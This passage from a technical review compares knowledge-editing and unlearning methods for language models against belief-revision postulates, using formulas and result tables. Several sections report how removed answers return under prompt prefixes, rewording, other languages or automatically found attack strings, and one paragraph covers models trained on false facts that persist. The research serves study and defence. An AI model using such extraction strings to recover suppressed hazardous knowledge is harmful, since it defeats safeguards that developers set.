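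The way ROME computes an edit may explain this. It computes the key at the last token of the subject's name, before the model reaches "is" or "is not", so both edits write to the same place. The word "not" can affect only the search for the new value, which is chosen to make "English" probable. Liu and colleagues similarly propose that these methods link the subject to the target word and make little use of the words between them. They also found that edited models performed significantly worse when asked whether the new fact was true or false, a question that the target word doesn't answer.

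Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, used editing to improve models' judgements of negated statements. Llama 3 8B, for example, correctly judged whether an answer contained a factual error 76.5 percent of the time, but only 55.3 percent after the researchers added "not" to the answers and reversed the correct labels. They then used AlphaEdit to write negated versions of 1,000 factual statements into the model. This slightly improved its judgements of negated text, but its performance on affirmative text fell in one of the datasets. Because the inserted negations were consistent with the facts, the experiment didn't test whether a denial can overturn a belief.

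### A successful denial is a revision

Suppose training on the denial worked perfectly, so that the model rejected "Paris" in every context and drew the right conclusions. In AGM terms, the result would be the revision K * ¬p, where p is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The model would believe that the tower is somewhere else, whereas after the contraction K − p it would have no opinion about whether the tower is in Paris.

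The difference affects how a model responds to new evidence. If a photograph caption places the tower in Paris, a model that believes the denial should call the caption wrong when asked to assess it, while a model that has lost the belief has no grounds of its own for rejecting it.

### Lowering the old answer directly

The most direct way to act against the assertion is to penalise "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Unlikelihood training does this with the loss:

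L = −log(1 − p_Paris)

With a step size of 1, a training step that adjusts the scores directly lowers the score of "Paris" by p_Paris and raises the score of each alternative j by p_Paris p_j / (1 − p_Paris). If "Paris" has probability 0.90, "Rome" 0.02 and all other answers combined 0.08, the score of "Paris" changes by −0.90, that of "Rome" by +0.18 and those of the other answers by a combined +0.72. The penalty shrinks as "Paris" becomes less likely.

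Most unlearning methods start from gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text. For a prompt x and an unwanted response y, the developer minimises:

L_GA = log π(y | x)

Here π is the model's probability for the whole response. On our single prompt, each step lowers the score of "Paris" by 1 − p_Paris and raises each rival's score by p_j. The unlikelihood step has the same direction but a different size. Gradient ascent lowers the score of "Paris" by only 0.10 when its probability is 0.90, but by 0.99 when its probability has fallen to 0.01 and there is little left to remove. The loss has no minimum, so training never converges.

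Gradient ascent can severely damage the whole model. In one example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, a model trained this way answered a question about a man's parents by repeating the word "always". It scored zero on all three measures of remaining knowledge, which would ordinarily count as successful unlearning. The gradient difference method adds a normal training loss on texts the model should retain, but the unlearning term tends to outweigh this loss and still damages the model.

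Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the response becomes less likely. If π₀ is the original model and β is a constant that the developer chooses, its loss is:

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^β)

Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

At the start, r = 1 and w = 1. If β = 1, w falls to 0.18 when the response is a tenth as likely as it was, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Weighted gradient ascent, another variant, applies a similar correction to each token by multiplying its term by the token's probability raised to a chosen power.

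A developer can instead train the model to answer "I don't know". The loss is then the ordinary one for fine-tuning on a new answer:

L = −log π("I don't know" | x)

"Paris" loses probability only because it competes with the refusal, just as it competed with "Rome".

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods by the answers each is meant to produce. The table adapts that comparison to the tower.

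| Training target | Intended answers | Difference from contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression (gradient ascent, NPO) | "Paris" is very unlikely | Nothing determines which answers replace it |
| Refusal | "I don't know" is almost certain | The model may refuse and still use the belief elsewhere |
| Uniform distribution | Every candidate answer is equally likely | The model may also lose the belief that the tower is in a city |

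These losses act on responses to particular prompts, not on the proposition that the tower is in Paris, so a change in belief again depends on generalisation. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also describes objectives that change the activations in hidden layers to match a chosen reference. These objectives act on more than the model's output, but they still start from prompts that the developer has selected.

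### Where the removed probability goes

Gradient ascent raises each rival answer's score in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the most probable rival gains most. The table shows this for a model that can answer "Paris", "the French capital", "Rome" or something else, with all other answers grouped as one. Each step has size 1 and adjusts the four scores directly.

| Steps taken | "Paris" | "The French capital" | "Rome" | Other |
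|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Deleting "Paris" and rescaling the other probabilities would have put "the French capital" at 0.60. Gradient ascent raises it to 0.82 and still leaves "Paris" at 0.07. Anyone who measured only the probability of the exact word "Paris" would conclude that the model had forgotten, although it names the same city nearly 90 percent of the time.

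*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* calls this the squeezing effect. One of its examples comes from TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. In the original model's output, one author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO reduced the probability of that response from 0.98 to 0.06, and the output's measured overlap with the original wording fell from 1.00 to 0.20. The new output was "She mainly writes in English."

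To find out how common this was, the researchers sampled many responses from the original model and sorted them by probability. The most probable responses were the closest in meaning to the original answers. Both gradient ascent and NPO initially made these responses more likely. Their probability later collapsed under gradient ascent, as the model's language broke down, but stayed high under NPO. The NPO model's answers were also considerably closer in meaning to the originals than the answers of a model retrained without the data. NPO therefore changed the wording more than it removed the belief.

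The researchers' remedy is to suppress the likely alternatives too. They call these the model's "beliefs", meaning simply the outputs in which it has most confidence, which is narrower than the dispositional definition used here. The first version, BS-T, works on tokens. At each position, it takes the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, giving a distribution q. It then mixes q with the original target token e, which has all the probability on one token:

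t = λq + (1 − λ)e

Training lowers the log-probabilities of all these tokens in proportion to t. This makes the upward push on a rival j smaller than in gradient ascent by λq_j. At step 8 in the table, gradient ascent raises the score of "the French capital" by 0.44. If λ = 0.5 and q covers only the two names for Paris, BS-T raises it by 0.18. BS-T therefore slows the shift but doesn't necessarily reverse it. When the researchers measured whole models, however, the probabilities of both the target and its likely alternatives fell throughout training.

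BS-S, the second version, samples complete responses that the model is confident in and adds them to the texts to forget. If training suppresses "Paris" and the model instead answers "It's on the Champ de Mars in the French capital", BS-S adds that answer too. On TOFU, the researchers combined forgetting and preserved ability into one score. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget a tenth of the data, NPO scored 0.58, BS-S 0.61 and the retrained model 0.64. When an 8-billion-parameter model had to forget a hundredth of the data, the scores were 0.44, 0.49 and 0.62, so BS-S was still well below retraining.

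On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, BS-S reduced accuracy on biology questions from 64 to 26 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. NPO reduced it to 27 percent, but also lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 58 to 44 percent, compared with 54 for BS-S. Penalising rephrasings helps with the leak that the squeezing effect creates, but BS-S finds its targets by sampling answers to the developer's prompts. It can therefore miss a belief that appears only when the model writes an itinerary or does a calculation, and later training may restore a belief that it suppressed.

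### Deleting a source and giving up a proposition

Cong and colleagues express the retraining standard for unlearning as a correction to the original model's answers. Let D be all the training data, D_f the part to forget, and p_D and p_R the answer probabilities of the original model and of one retrained without D_f. For an answer y to a question x, the ideal correction is:

Δ(y, x) = log p_D(y | x) − log p_R(y | x)

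Subtracting this from the original log-probabilities gives exactly the retrained model's answers. But p_R is unknown unless someone does the retraining. Qiu and colleagues note that retraining is generally infeasible for large language models because of the amount of data, and that outside auditors rarely have access to the data.

A scheme called SISA avoids most of the retraining otherwise needed to delete a text. The developer divides the training data into parts and saves copies of the model during training. To delete a text, they return to a copy saved before the model was trained on it and repeat only the later training, leaving the text out. This guarantees that the text's influence is removed, but it doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

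Continuing to train a model on clean data doesn't undo what it learned from false data. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes models trained on false capital cities. In one experiment, the researchers gave a Qwen model 2,048 further updates on text that excluded the affected countries. The model then began its answer with the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. In earlier experiments with four model families, false answers also persisted after this kind of training, while an equal amount of training on the true statements suppressed them.

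Even exact retraining differs from AGM contraction, because it deletes sources and contraction gives up a proposition. We can express the difference with a belief base B that has one entry for each training text. If F is the set of texts to forget, retraining corresponds to:

Cn(B \ F)

This formula removes F even if p still follows from what remains, so a retrained model might still work out "Paris" from descriptions of the view from Montmartre.

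Retraining can also remove too much. If an article in F is the only text that gives the tower's height, the retrained model loses the height along with the location. Contraction by p should preserve the height, because the height doesn't help imply that the tower is in Paris. Benchmarks such as TOFU largely hide both differences. They test facts about invented authors, so no other text supports those facts, and deleting the sources also removes the reasons for the beliefs.

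When other data supports a fact, the retraining standard and the success postulate can require opposite changes. Cong and colleagues prove that if the retrained model would give a set of answers probability ρ, and an unlearning method limits that probability to α < ρ, the two models differ by at least ρ − α in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. For example, if the descriptions of the view would lead the retrained model to give "Paris" a probability of 0.40, and the method lowers it to 0.05, the difference is at least 0.35. This difference is an error under the retraining standard but progress under the success postulate. If the developer suppresses only the exact wording, the model can still produce rephrasings of the answer.

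Cong and colleagues' own method, EASE, estimates the correction with two small assistant models. The first learns from the texts to forget and similar texts to keep, and the second only from the similar texts to keep. When the original model answers a question, EASE adjusts its scores as follows:

z_EASE = z_original − β₁z_first + β₂z_second

The constants β₁ and β₂ set the strength of each adjustment. EASE had the best combined score in five of six main TOFU settings. It corrects the output while the model is answering and leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the original model without the assistants still gets the old answer, even though the combined system may no longer give it.

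### Subtracting the old answer before training on the new one

Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, combine forgetting with replacement. Their method, F-Learning, follows the same order as the Levi identity, in which an agent gives up the old belief before adding the new one. Let θ be the model's weights and FT(θ, data) the weights after fine-tuning on some data. The developer first trains a copy of the model on the old facts and records the change:

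Δ_old = FT(θ, old facts) − θ

They then subtract a multiple λ of this change from the original weights and fine-tune the result on the new facts:

θ′ = θ − λΔ_old

θ* = FT(θ′, new facts)

In the running example, the copy receives more training on "Paris", the subtraction moves the original model the opposite way, and then training on "Rome" begins. The table compares F-Learning with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, with scores given as percentages. ZsRE is a set of factual questions, and CounterFact contains false statements like the one about Darrieux.

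| Model and dataset | Method | New answer | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ZsRE | Fine-tuning | 81.0 | 74.7 | 70.5 |
| | F-Learning | 84.7 | 81.5 | 70.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | Fine-tuning | 66.0 | 44.1 | 28.3 |
| | F-Learning | 69.5 | 45.6 | 28.4 |
| Llama 7B, ZsRE | Fine-tuning | 70.5 | 66.7 | 65.3 |
| | F-Learning | 83.1 | 79.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama 7B, CounterFact | Fine-tuning | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.5 |
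| | F-Learning | 56.4 | 39.8 | 31.9 |

The gains range from a few points to 24. On a third model, BLOOM 7B, the rate of new answers rose by only 0.2 points. Subtracting the full weight change sometimes destroyed the model's core functions, so Ni and colleagues also tried learning Δ_old with LoRA. LoRA trains a small set of added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. On CounterFact with Llama 2, learning Δ_old this way raised the rate of new answers to 78.7 percent, well above both methods in the table.

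Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) found smaller benefits in *CoME*, where they tested F-Learning on 10,000 CounterFact edits. Compared with fine-tuning, it raised the success rate (efficacy) from 29.0 to 30.5 percent on GPT-J and from 20.0 to 25.0 percent on Llama 3 8B. MEMIT achieved over 90 percent on both models without a separate forgetting step, so high efficacy doesn't require one.

Jung and colleagues' own method is designed to remove the old answer during the edit. It computes one vector that promotes the new answer and another that promotes the old one. It estimates what the two vectors share, which should include general language ability, and subtracts only the rest of the old answer's vector. Adding this method to MEMIT on GPT-J raised the paraphrase score from 88.6 to 91.1 percent and lowered locality from 73.7 to 73.2 percent. The old answer was evidently interfering with some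 paraphrases, but the gain was modest, so it is unclear how much of the old answer the subtraction removed.

F-Learning follows the same order as the Levi identity, but its first step doesn't behave like AGM contraction. Under the vacuity postulate, giving up something the agent doesn't believe changes nothing, but Ni and colleagues warn that subtracting facts the model never learned may damage its normal knowledge. To make the subtraction meaningful, they first trained every base model on three passes through the old facts. The subtraction may therefore have undone part of that recent training and had less effect on what the model learned in pre-training. Correcting a fact like the tower's location would be harder because the model learned it in pre-training.

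For a short period of training, Δ_old points in the direction that makes the old answers more likely, so subtracting it is approximately a step of gradient ascent on those answers. Subtracting it could then have the same side effect, making "the French capital" more likely as "Paris" becomes less likely. The equivalence is only approximate because the fine-tuning on old facts takes many steps.

Better paraphrase scores don't show that the belief was gone before the second step either. In the earlier calculation, training raised the log-odds of "Rome" against "Paris" from −3.8 to +5.3, and the model's answer changed only in contexts that received at least 42 percent of that shift. If the subtraction only weakens "Paris", so that the log-odds start at −2.0, and training again stops at +5.3, a context needs to receive only 27 percent of the shift. More paraphrases would then switch to "Rome",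 even though "Paris" was still over seven times as likely when the second step began.

The scores in the table come from models that have completed both steps, so they don't show whether the belief was removed or only weakened in this way. Testing the weights θ′ between the steps could show this, because a model that had lost the belief would have no settled answer about the tower's city, however the question was worded.

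## Old answers that return when the wording or context changes

If training has removed the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, extensionality implies that rewording the question should not bring back the answer "Paris". Success implies that adding a sentence before the question should not bring it back either, unless that sentence gives the model a reason to return to the old belief.

Edits carry over to paraphrases better in some tests than in others. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), models wrote out their answers and another language model judged them. After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 82 percent of the ZsRE questions used for the edits and 79 percent of their paraphrases. On CounterFact, the rates were 88 and 49 percent.

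One reason for such gaps is that training ties the new answer to the words that came before it. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) studied models edited with longer passages. The models often failed to recall a new fact when asked about it directly, but the answer's probability almost recovered when the researchers put the original preceding text before the question.

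### Prompts that mention the old answer

A model that fails on a paraphrase has not necessarily gone back to its old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, looked specifically for such returns. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but the old one when a prefix comes before the same prompt. They used three kinds of prefix, which for the tower would be:

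- a summary of up to three sentences from Wikipedia's article on Paris
- the word "Paris" repeated several times
- the question "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris?"

The tests covered seven methods on Llama 3 8B and on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact. The efficacy and paraphrase scores come from the cases used for the summary test. PMET and r-ROME are variants of MEMIT and ROME, respectively, and MEND trains a second network to compute the edits.

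| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Old answer after summary | After repetition | After question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 80.5 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 98.3 | 65.3 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 94.9 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| r-ROME | 96.6 | 92.4 | 55.0 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
| MEMIT | 100.0 | 94.1 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 94.9 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
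| AlphaEdit | 100.0 | 83.9 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

AlphaEdit had perfect efficacy, but the model returned to the old answer in 72.5 percent of cases after reading the summary. Paraphrase scores predicted this failure poorly. MEND had the lowest paraphrase score, yet the model it edited returned to the old answer least often after reading the summary.

Xie and colleagues filtered the test set for failures, so these percentages don't show how often edits fail in general. They started with facts that the unedited model knew, edited them with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and kept the cases in which the old answer returned with at least one of these methods. The filter selected for ROME's failures but not AlphaEdit's, so it doesn't explain why AlphaEdit did worse than ROME.

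### How the old answer reaches the output

To trace the old answer, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the plain prompt and again with the prefix, then copied one token's activations at one layer from the second run into the first. Copying the activations for the last token of the subject's name, such as "Tower", had the most effect in the early layers, where it made the new answer less likely. For the last token of the whole prompt, copying had the most effect in the later layers, where it made the old answer more likely than the new one.

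They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to see which words those activations make most likely. With the prefix, the new answer built up more slowly at the subject's last token, for example in layers 5 to 15. This fits the algebra of ROME, because a prefix changes the activations at the subject's name, so the edited layer may output only part of the new value. The old answer still ranked below the new one at this token, so it must have overtaken it elsewhere.

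The old answer got much of its lead over the new one from a few attention heads in the later layers. Attention heads are the parts of an attention layer that separately carry information between tokens. Xie and colleagues used the logit lens to find the heads whose output gave the old answer a probability above 0.1, then set those heads' output to zero. In Llama 3 8B with ROME edits, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.2 to 35.6 percent, and the new answer's rose from 16.5 to 20.7 percent. The old answer was still ahead, so these heads account for only part of its return.

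Next, they looked inside the heads. A head multiplies its input x by an output matrix W, and singular value decomposition writes the result as a weighted sum of fixed directions uᵢ:

Wx = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢᵀx) uᵢ

The input determines how strongly the head uses each direction. Xie and colleagues ranked the directions by how much removing each one reduced the old answer's probability under the logit lens. In one head, the top 5 percent of directions together put the old answer among the five most likely tokens in 64 percent of cases and the new answer in 5 percent. Removing the top 10 percent of directions from the selected heads lowered the old answer's probability in the model's output from 61.4 to 48.6 percent and raised the new answer's from 16.1 to 22.7 percent.

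Xie and colleagues conclude that these directions encode the original knowledge. Their interventions show that the directions help produce the old answer. But the prefixes contain that answer, so a head that only copied "Paris" from the prompt could give the same results.

### Whether the prefix merely primes the model

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models give a higher probability to any token that has appeared in their prompt, even a random one. Tokens that started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001 could become 10 to 100 times as likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off 36 of the 1,024 attention heads largely removed the effect for questions about capital cities, with little damage to other abilities. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found the same tendency for whole sentences, including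 false ones, across 26 models, though it was weaker in larger models.

A boost of this size could reverse some edits even if the model has no separate store of old beliefs. Suppose training has made "Rome" 50 times as likely as "Paris". If a prefix multiplies the probability of "Paris" by 100 and leaves that of "Rome" roughly unchanged, "Paris" becomes twice as likely as "Rome". If "Rome" had been 200 times as likely before the prefix, it would still be twice as likely as "Paris" after it. A reversal may therefore show only that the new answer's lead was small.

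Park, Choi and colleagues provide a partial control in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025). They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, such as changing Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, and placed different sentences before the prompt. A response counted as a success only if it mentioned the new answer and not the old one. The table gives the success rates in percent, including the unedited model's.

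| Sentence before the prompt | Unedited model | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 |
| Names the new answer | 40.1 | 93.6 |
| Contains a word related to the new answer | 13.0 | 88.0 |
| Names the old answer | 0.4 | 46.4 |
| Contains a word related to the old answer | 0.9 | 72.7 |

Sentences that named the new answer, such as one about athletes who move from soccer to other sports, raised the unedited model's rate of new answers by 39 percentage points, even though it had never believed that Jordan played soccer. After the edits, naming the old answer lowered the success rate by 45 points. Sentences with related words produced a rise of 12 points before the edits and a fall of 18 points after them. Priming could therefore account for most of the drop in success that these prefixes cause. The comparison is inexact because the strict scoring would count an edited model's "soccer,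 not basketball" as a failure.

The content of the added text matters. In a separate test that put the added sentence in the user's message, MEMIT succeeded 87.4 percent of the time after a random sentence and 73.9 percent of the time after one with a word related to the old answer. This difference rules out the explanation that all extra text is equally disruptive, but the related word could still have primed the old answer by association.

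Some editing methods are less affected by these prefixes. Park and colleagues' method, CoRE, computes the edit using prefixes that name the old and new answers, and penalises differences between the resulting activations. When the prefix named the old answer, CoRE succeeded 55.4 percent of the time. Another method, EMMET, succeeded 78.0 percent of the time, but it lowered the model's average score on general ability tests from 49.9 to 7.4.

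A better control would compare the model's old answer with a similar city that it never gave as an answer. After training a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an experimenter could test one prefix that mentions Paris and another that mentions Madrid. If each prefix only primes the city it mentions, the probabilities of "Paris" and "Madrid" should rise by about the same factor. If "Paris" gained much more, its prefix would be reactivating something left over from the old belief. If both gained by the same factor but "Paris" started out more likely, the edit would have weakened the old association without removing it.

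The experimenter should also test facts that the model learned in pre-training, such as the Colosseum being in Rome, with a prefix that names a false alternative. These should be facts that the model is as confident of as the edited ones. If the prefix changed the model's answers more often for the edited facts, those facts would be less stable than ordinary beliefs held with the same confidence. The experimenter should test both kinds of fact in the same edited model, because *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) finds that many successive edits change how a model weighs documents against its memory, even for unedited facts.

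Repeating Xie and colleagues' test with the priming heads switched off would show how often the old answer's return depends on copying. Prompts that explicitly endorse the old answer, like one used in *SAKE* (2025), are less useful here because a model that fully believed "Rome" might still reasonably defer to someone who told it that "Paris" was correct.

### Longer answers and written-out reasoning

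When a model starts returning to its old answer in its own text, priming by the user's prompt can't explain the return. Standard tests of editing rarely reveal such returns, because they often supply the correct earlier tokens while the model answers and ignore everything past the length of the expected answer. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B continue until it stopped naturally, ROME's success rate fell from 95 to 48 percent, and a fine-tuning method's rate fell from 100 to 20 percent. Across six methods, the average success rate was 38.5 percent on questions that Llama 2 7B had originally answered wrongly, compared with about 96 percent under the usual tests.

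Much of this drop may be unrelated to old beliefs. Yang and colleagues describe the extra text as repetition, irrelevant information or errors, such as a statement that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. These faults show that the edit did not make the model reliably answer correctly, but they do not identify cases in which the original answer returned.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, counted answers in which a model asserts the new fact and then denies it. In their main example, a Llama 3.1 8B model edited with AlphaEdit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then corrects itself to Paris. Depending on the method, this happened in 4.1 to 29.3 percent of that model's answers to direct questions. They also used prompts that mentioned both answers and asked for more detail about the subject. When they counted failures on either kind of prompt,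 the rate was close to 30 percent for AlphaEdit and up to 47.3 percent for AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning.

For comparison, Li and colleagues made unedited models begin their replies with the new answer. Qwen 2.5 7B went on to contradict it in 95.6 percent of cases. This result is better understood as a baseline for a model whose belief has not changed, although Li and colleagues take it as proof that isolated edits inevitably clash with a model's other knowledge. The edited models contradicted themselves much less often, so the edits had done more than change the first words of the reply.

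The denials almost disappeared when the prompt explained the change with a story, such as the tower being dismantled and moved to Rome under a diplomatic agreement. The unedited Qwen model's denial rate fell from 95.6 to 6.6 percent. The story presents the new location as a change in the world rather than a correction, so the tower can still have stood in Paris until it moved. Li and colleagues then trained models to answer without the story as they had answered with it, which reduced self-contradiction to as little as 1.8 percent. This is good evidence that the models' beliefs became more coherent, but not that the old belief was removed, since the story preserves "Paris" as a belief about the past.

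Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have more chances to recover an old belief. *ThinkEval* (2025) gives the example of an edit that changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The model may still name Ron Weasley as Harry's schoolmate, place Ron in Gryffindor, and place Gryffindor at Hogwarts, which together imply that Harry attends Hogwarts.

In *CRANE* (2026), a reasoning model that also processes images explicitly rejected an edited fact in its written reasoning. It rejected the fact because of the image's content, so this is weaker evidence that the old belief survived in the weights. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports a different failure, in which a model edited with AlphaEdit reasoned incoherently and did not use the new fact correctly.

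### Other languages

Translating a question changes every word but keeps the content, so it is a demanding test of whether an edit holds when the wording changes. Verma and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B in English with AlphaEdit, then tested it in English and other languages. On CounterFact, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 97.0 percent of cases in English and 89.6 percent in German, but only 58.7 percent in Hindi, 57.9 percent in Chinese and 54.1 percent in Urdu.

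Even these scores may overstate how well the edit carried over to other languages. If the model barely knew a fact in Urdu, the new answer could score higher than the old one in Urdu even if the edit had no effect there. ROME scored higher in German (72.6 percent) than in English (50.8 percent), the language of the edit, so the measure must reflect more than transfer from English.

*CLM-Bench* (2026) is a clearer case of layering. Researchers edited the same fact in Chinese and in English, using a different new answer for each, and the model then gave a different answer in each language. The same method might make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when asked in English and in Madrid when asked in Chinese. They found that the changes needed for the two languages pointed in almost perpendicular directions, and that editing in both languages together worked.

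Methods designed to transfer edits between languages can help an edit made in one language take effect in another. X-KDE, introduced in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025), performed 6.76 percent better on average than an earlier method after English edits, in tests in both English and Chinese.

### Reworded questions after unlearning

Unlearning should also work on questions that were not in the training data. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 methods on reworded questions. The table shows the average probability per token of the correct answer, in percent, for Llama 2 7B after unlearning 5 percent of TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors.

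| Model | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the data | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| Trained to say "I don't know", plus training on data to keep | 87.1 | 65.4 |
| PERMU | 39.2 | 30.1 |

Most methods in this test did not erase even the original wording, although Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods erase only the exact wording. The researchers had adjusted the learning rates so that all the models kept similar general ability, which limited how much they could forget. Their own method, PERMU, trains the model towards the predictions it makes when random noise disrupts the subject's name. It came closest to the retrained model on both kinds of question.

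The choice of measure matters for the model trained to refuse. Its written answers overlapped with the correct ones slightly less than the retrained model's did (36.6 against 39.6 percent), yet it still gave the correct answer a probability of 87.1 percent per token. That probability measures how well the model continues the correct answer when given its earlier words, whereas refusal training had mainly changed how the model started its reply.

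The forgotten answers also remained detectable inside the network. Wang and colleagues found that after gradient ascent, the first token of the correct answer rose rapidly in rank in the middle layers.

Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they extended their analysis to unlearning. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with gradient ascent to forget 50 subjects, one at a time, and collected questions that the model then refused to answer. An automated search found strings that, when added to a question, made the model give the old answer. They again selected only questions on which the attack had worked, which left a test set of 50 questions about 26 subjects. Some of the later attention heads still carried the old answer, and removing the top 10 percent of the directions responsible lowered the old answer's probability from 54.0 to 29.0 percent.

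These returns are harder to attribute to priming than the ones after editing, because the researchers did not write the answer into the prompt. The string could still contain clues, since the search was for text that would produce that answer. An experimenter could check this by giving the same string to a model retrained without the data. If that model also produced the answer, the string itself would be supplying the information.

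## Logical consequences and multi-hop questions after an edit

A model can give the edited answer to reworded questions without changing any of its other beliefs. The closure postulate is stricter, requiring a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome to also place it in Italy. A model that still answers "France" fails this test, but the failure is not yet evidence that it still believes "Paris", because it may have stored the country separately or be poor at combining facts in general.

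### Six tests of an edit's consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use the term "ripple effects" for the changes that should follow from an edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 edits based on recent additions to Wikidata, 1,000 on randomly chosen facts and 1,000 on facts about popular subjects. The table applies its six criteria to the tower, except for preservation, which needs a relation that can have several correct answers, such as a person's siblings, rather than a building's location.

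| Criterion | What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Accept what follows by a general rule | The tower is in Italy, because Rome is |
| Compositionality I | Combine the new fact with a fact about the new answer | The mayor of the city where the tower stands is the mayor of Rome |
| Compositionality II | Combine the new fact with a fact that leads to the edited subject | Gustave Eiffel's best-known work is in Rome |
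| Subject aliasing | Give the new answer for other names of the subject | "La Tour Eiffel" is in Rome |
| Preservation | Keep the other items when the edit adds one to a list | After Prince gains a new sibling, Tyka Nelson is still his sibling |
| Relation specificity | Keep facts about the subject that the edit does not affect | The tower is still made of iron |

Logical generalisation and the two kinds of composition test closure, while preservation and relation specificity test minimal change. Cohen and colleagues scored a question only if the edit had worked and the model could already state the other facts needed to answer it, so that missing facts would not count as failures. For example, if an edit changed who someone's mother was, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children before asking who the person's siblings were.

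In the original tests, models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND averaged between 38 and 66 percent over the six criteria. They scored at least 86.8 percent on aliases in every setting. Scores on logical generalisation depended heavily on the subject. When edited with ROME, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 53.8 percent for random facts but 5.5 percent for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more of the model's stored facts about them have to change.

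They also left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. These models could therefore draw many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, but they did not do so when the same fact was edited into their weights.

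Those models are now old, but later editing methods still do badly on logical generalisation. In September 2025, Park and colleagues, who developed SUIT, tested three methods on 100 edits to popular subjects. The scores are percentages.

| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Aliases | Preservation | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.8 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 7.4 | 22.0 |
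| AlphaEdit | 21.0 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.7 |
| SUIT | 25.7 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |

MEMIT's scores are low even for aliases, so its edits must have had some problem besides missing consequences. AlphaEdit's results are more informative because the model it edited gave the new answer under every alias, yet it correctly answered about half of the Compositionality I questions and none of the Compositionality II questions.

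The two kinds of composition differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. "Who is the mayor of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" names the tower, so the model uses the edited fact first and then needs a fact about Rome. For "In which city is Gustave Eiffel's best-known work?", the model has to identify the tower before it can use the edited fact. This question does not contain the tower's name, which is where ROME and its successors write the new answer.

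There is still some reason for caution about the uniform zero scores. In the original tests, MEMIT averaged 39.1 percent on Compositionality II with GPT-2 XL, a much weaker model than those in use by 2025, so the result depends on more than the position of the edited fact.

### Adding the consequences as edits of their own

If a model does not derive the consequences of an edit, a developer can edit them in as well. For ChainEdit, Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for chains of relations that often link the same two things as a single relation. They found 3,120 candidate rules, such as "a person's mother is the spouse of their father", and kept about 180 that a language model judged always or usually true.

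Suppose an edit changes Alice's father to Carl. The rule then produces the query "The spouse of Carl is". If the model answers "Mary", the method edits the model to state both that Alice's father is Carl and that her mother is Mary.

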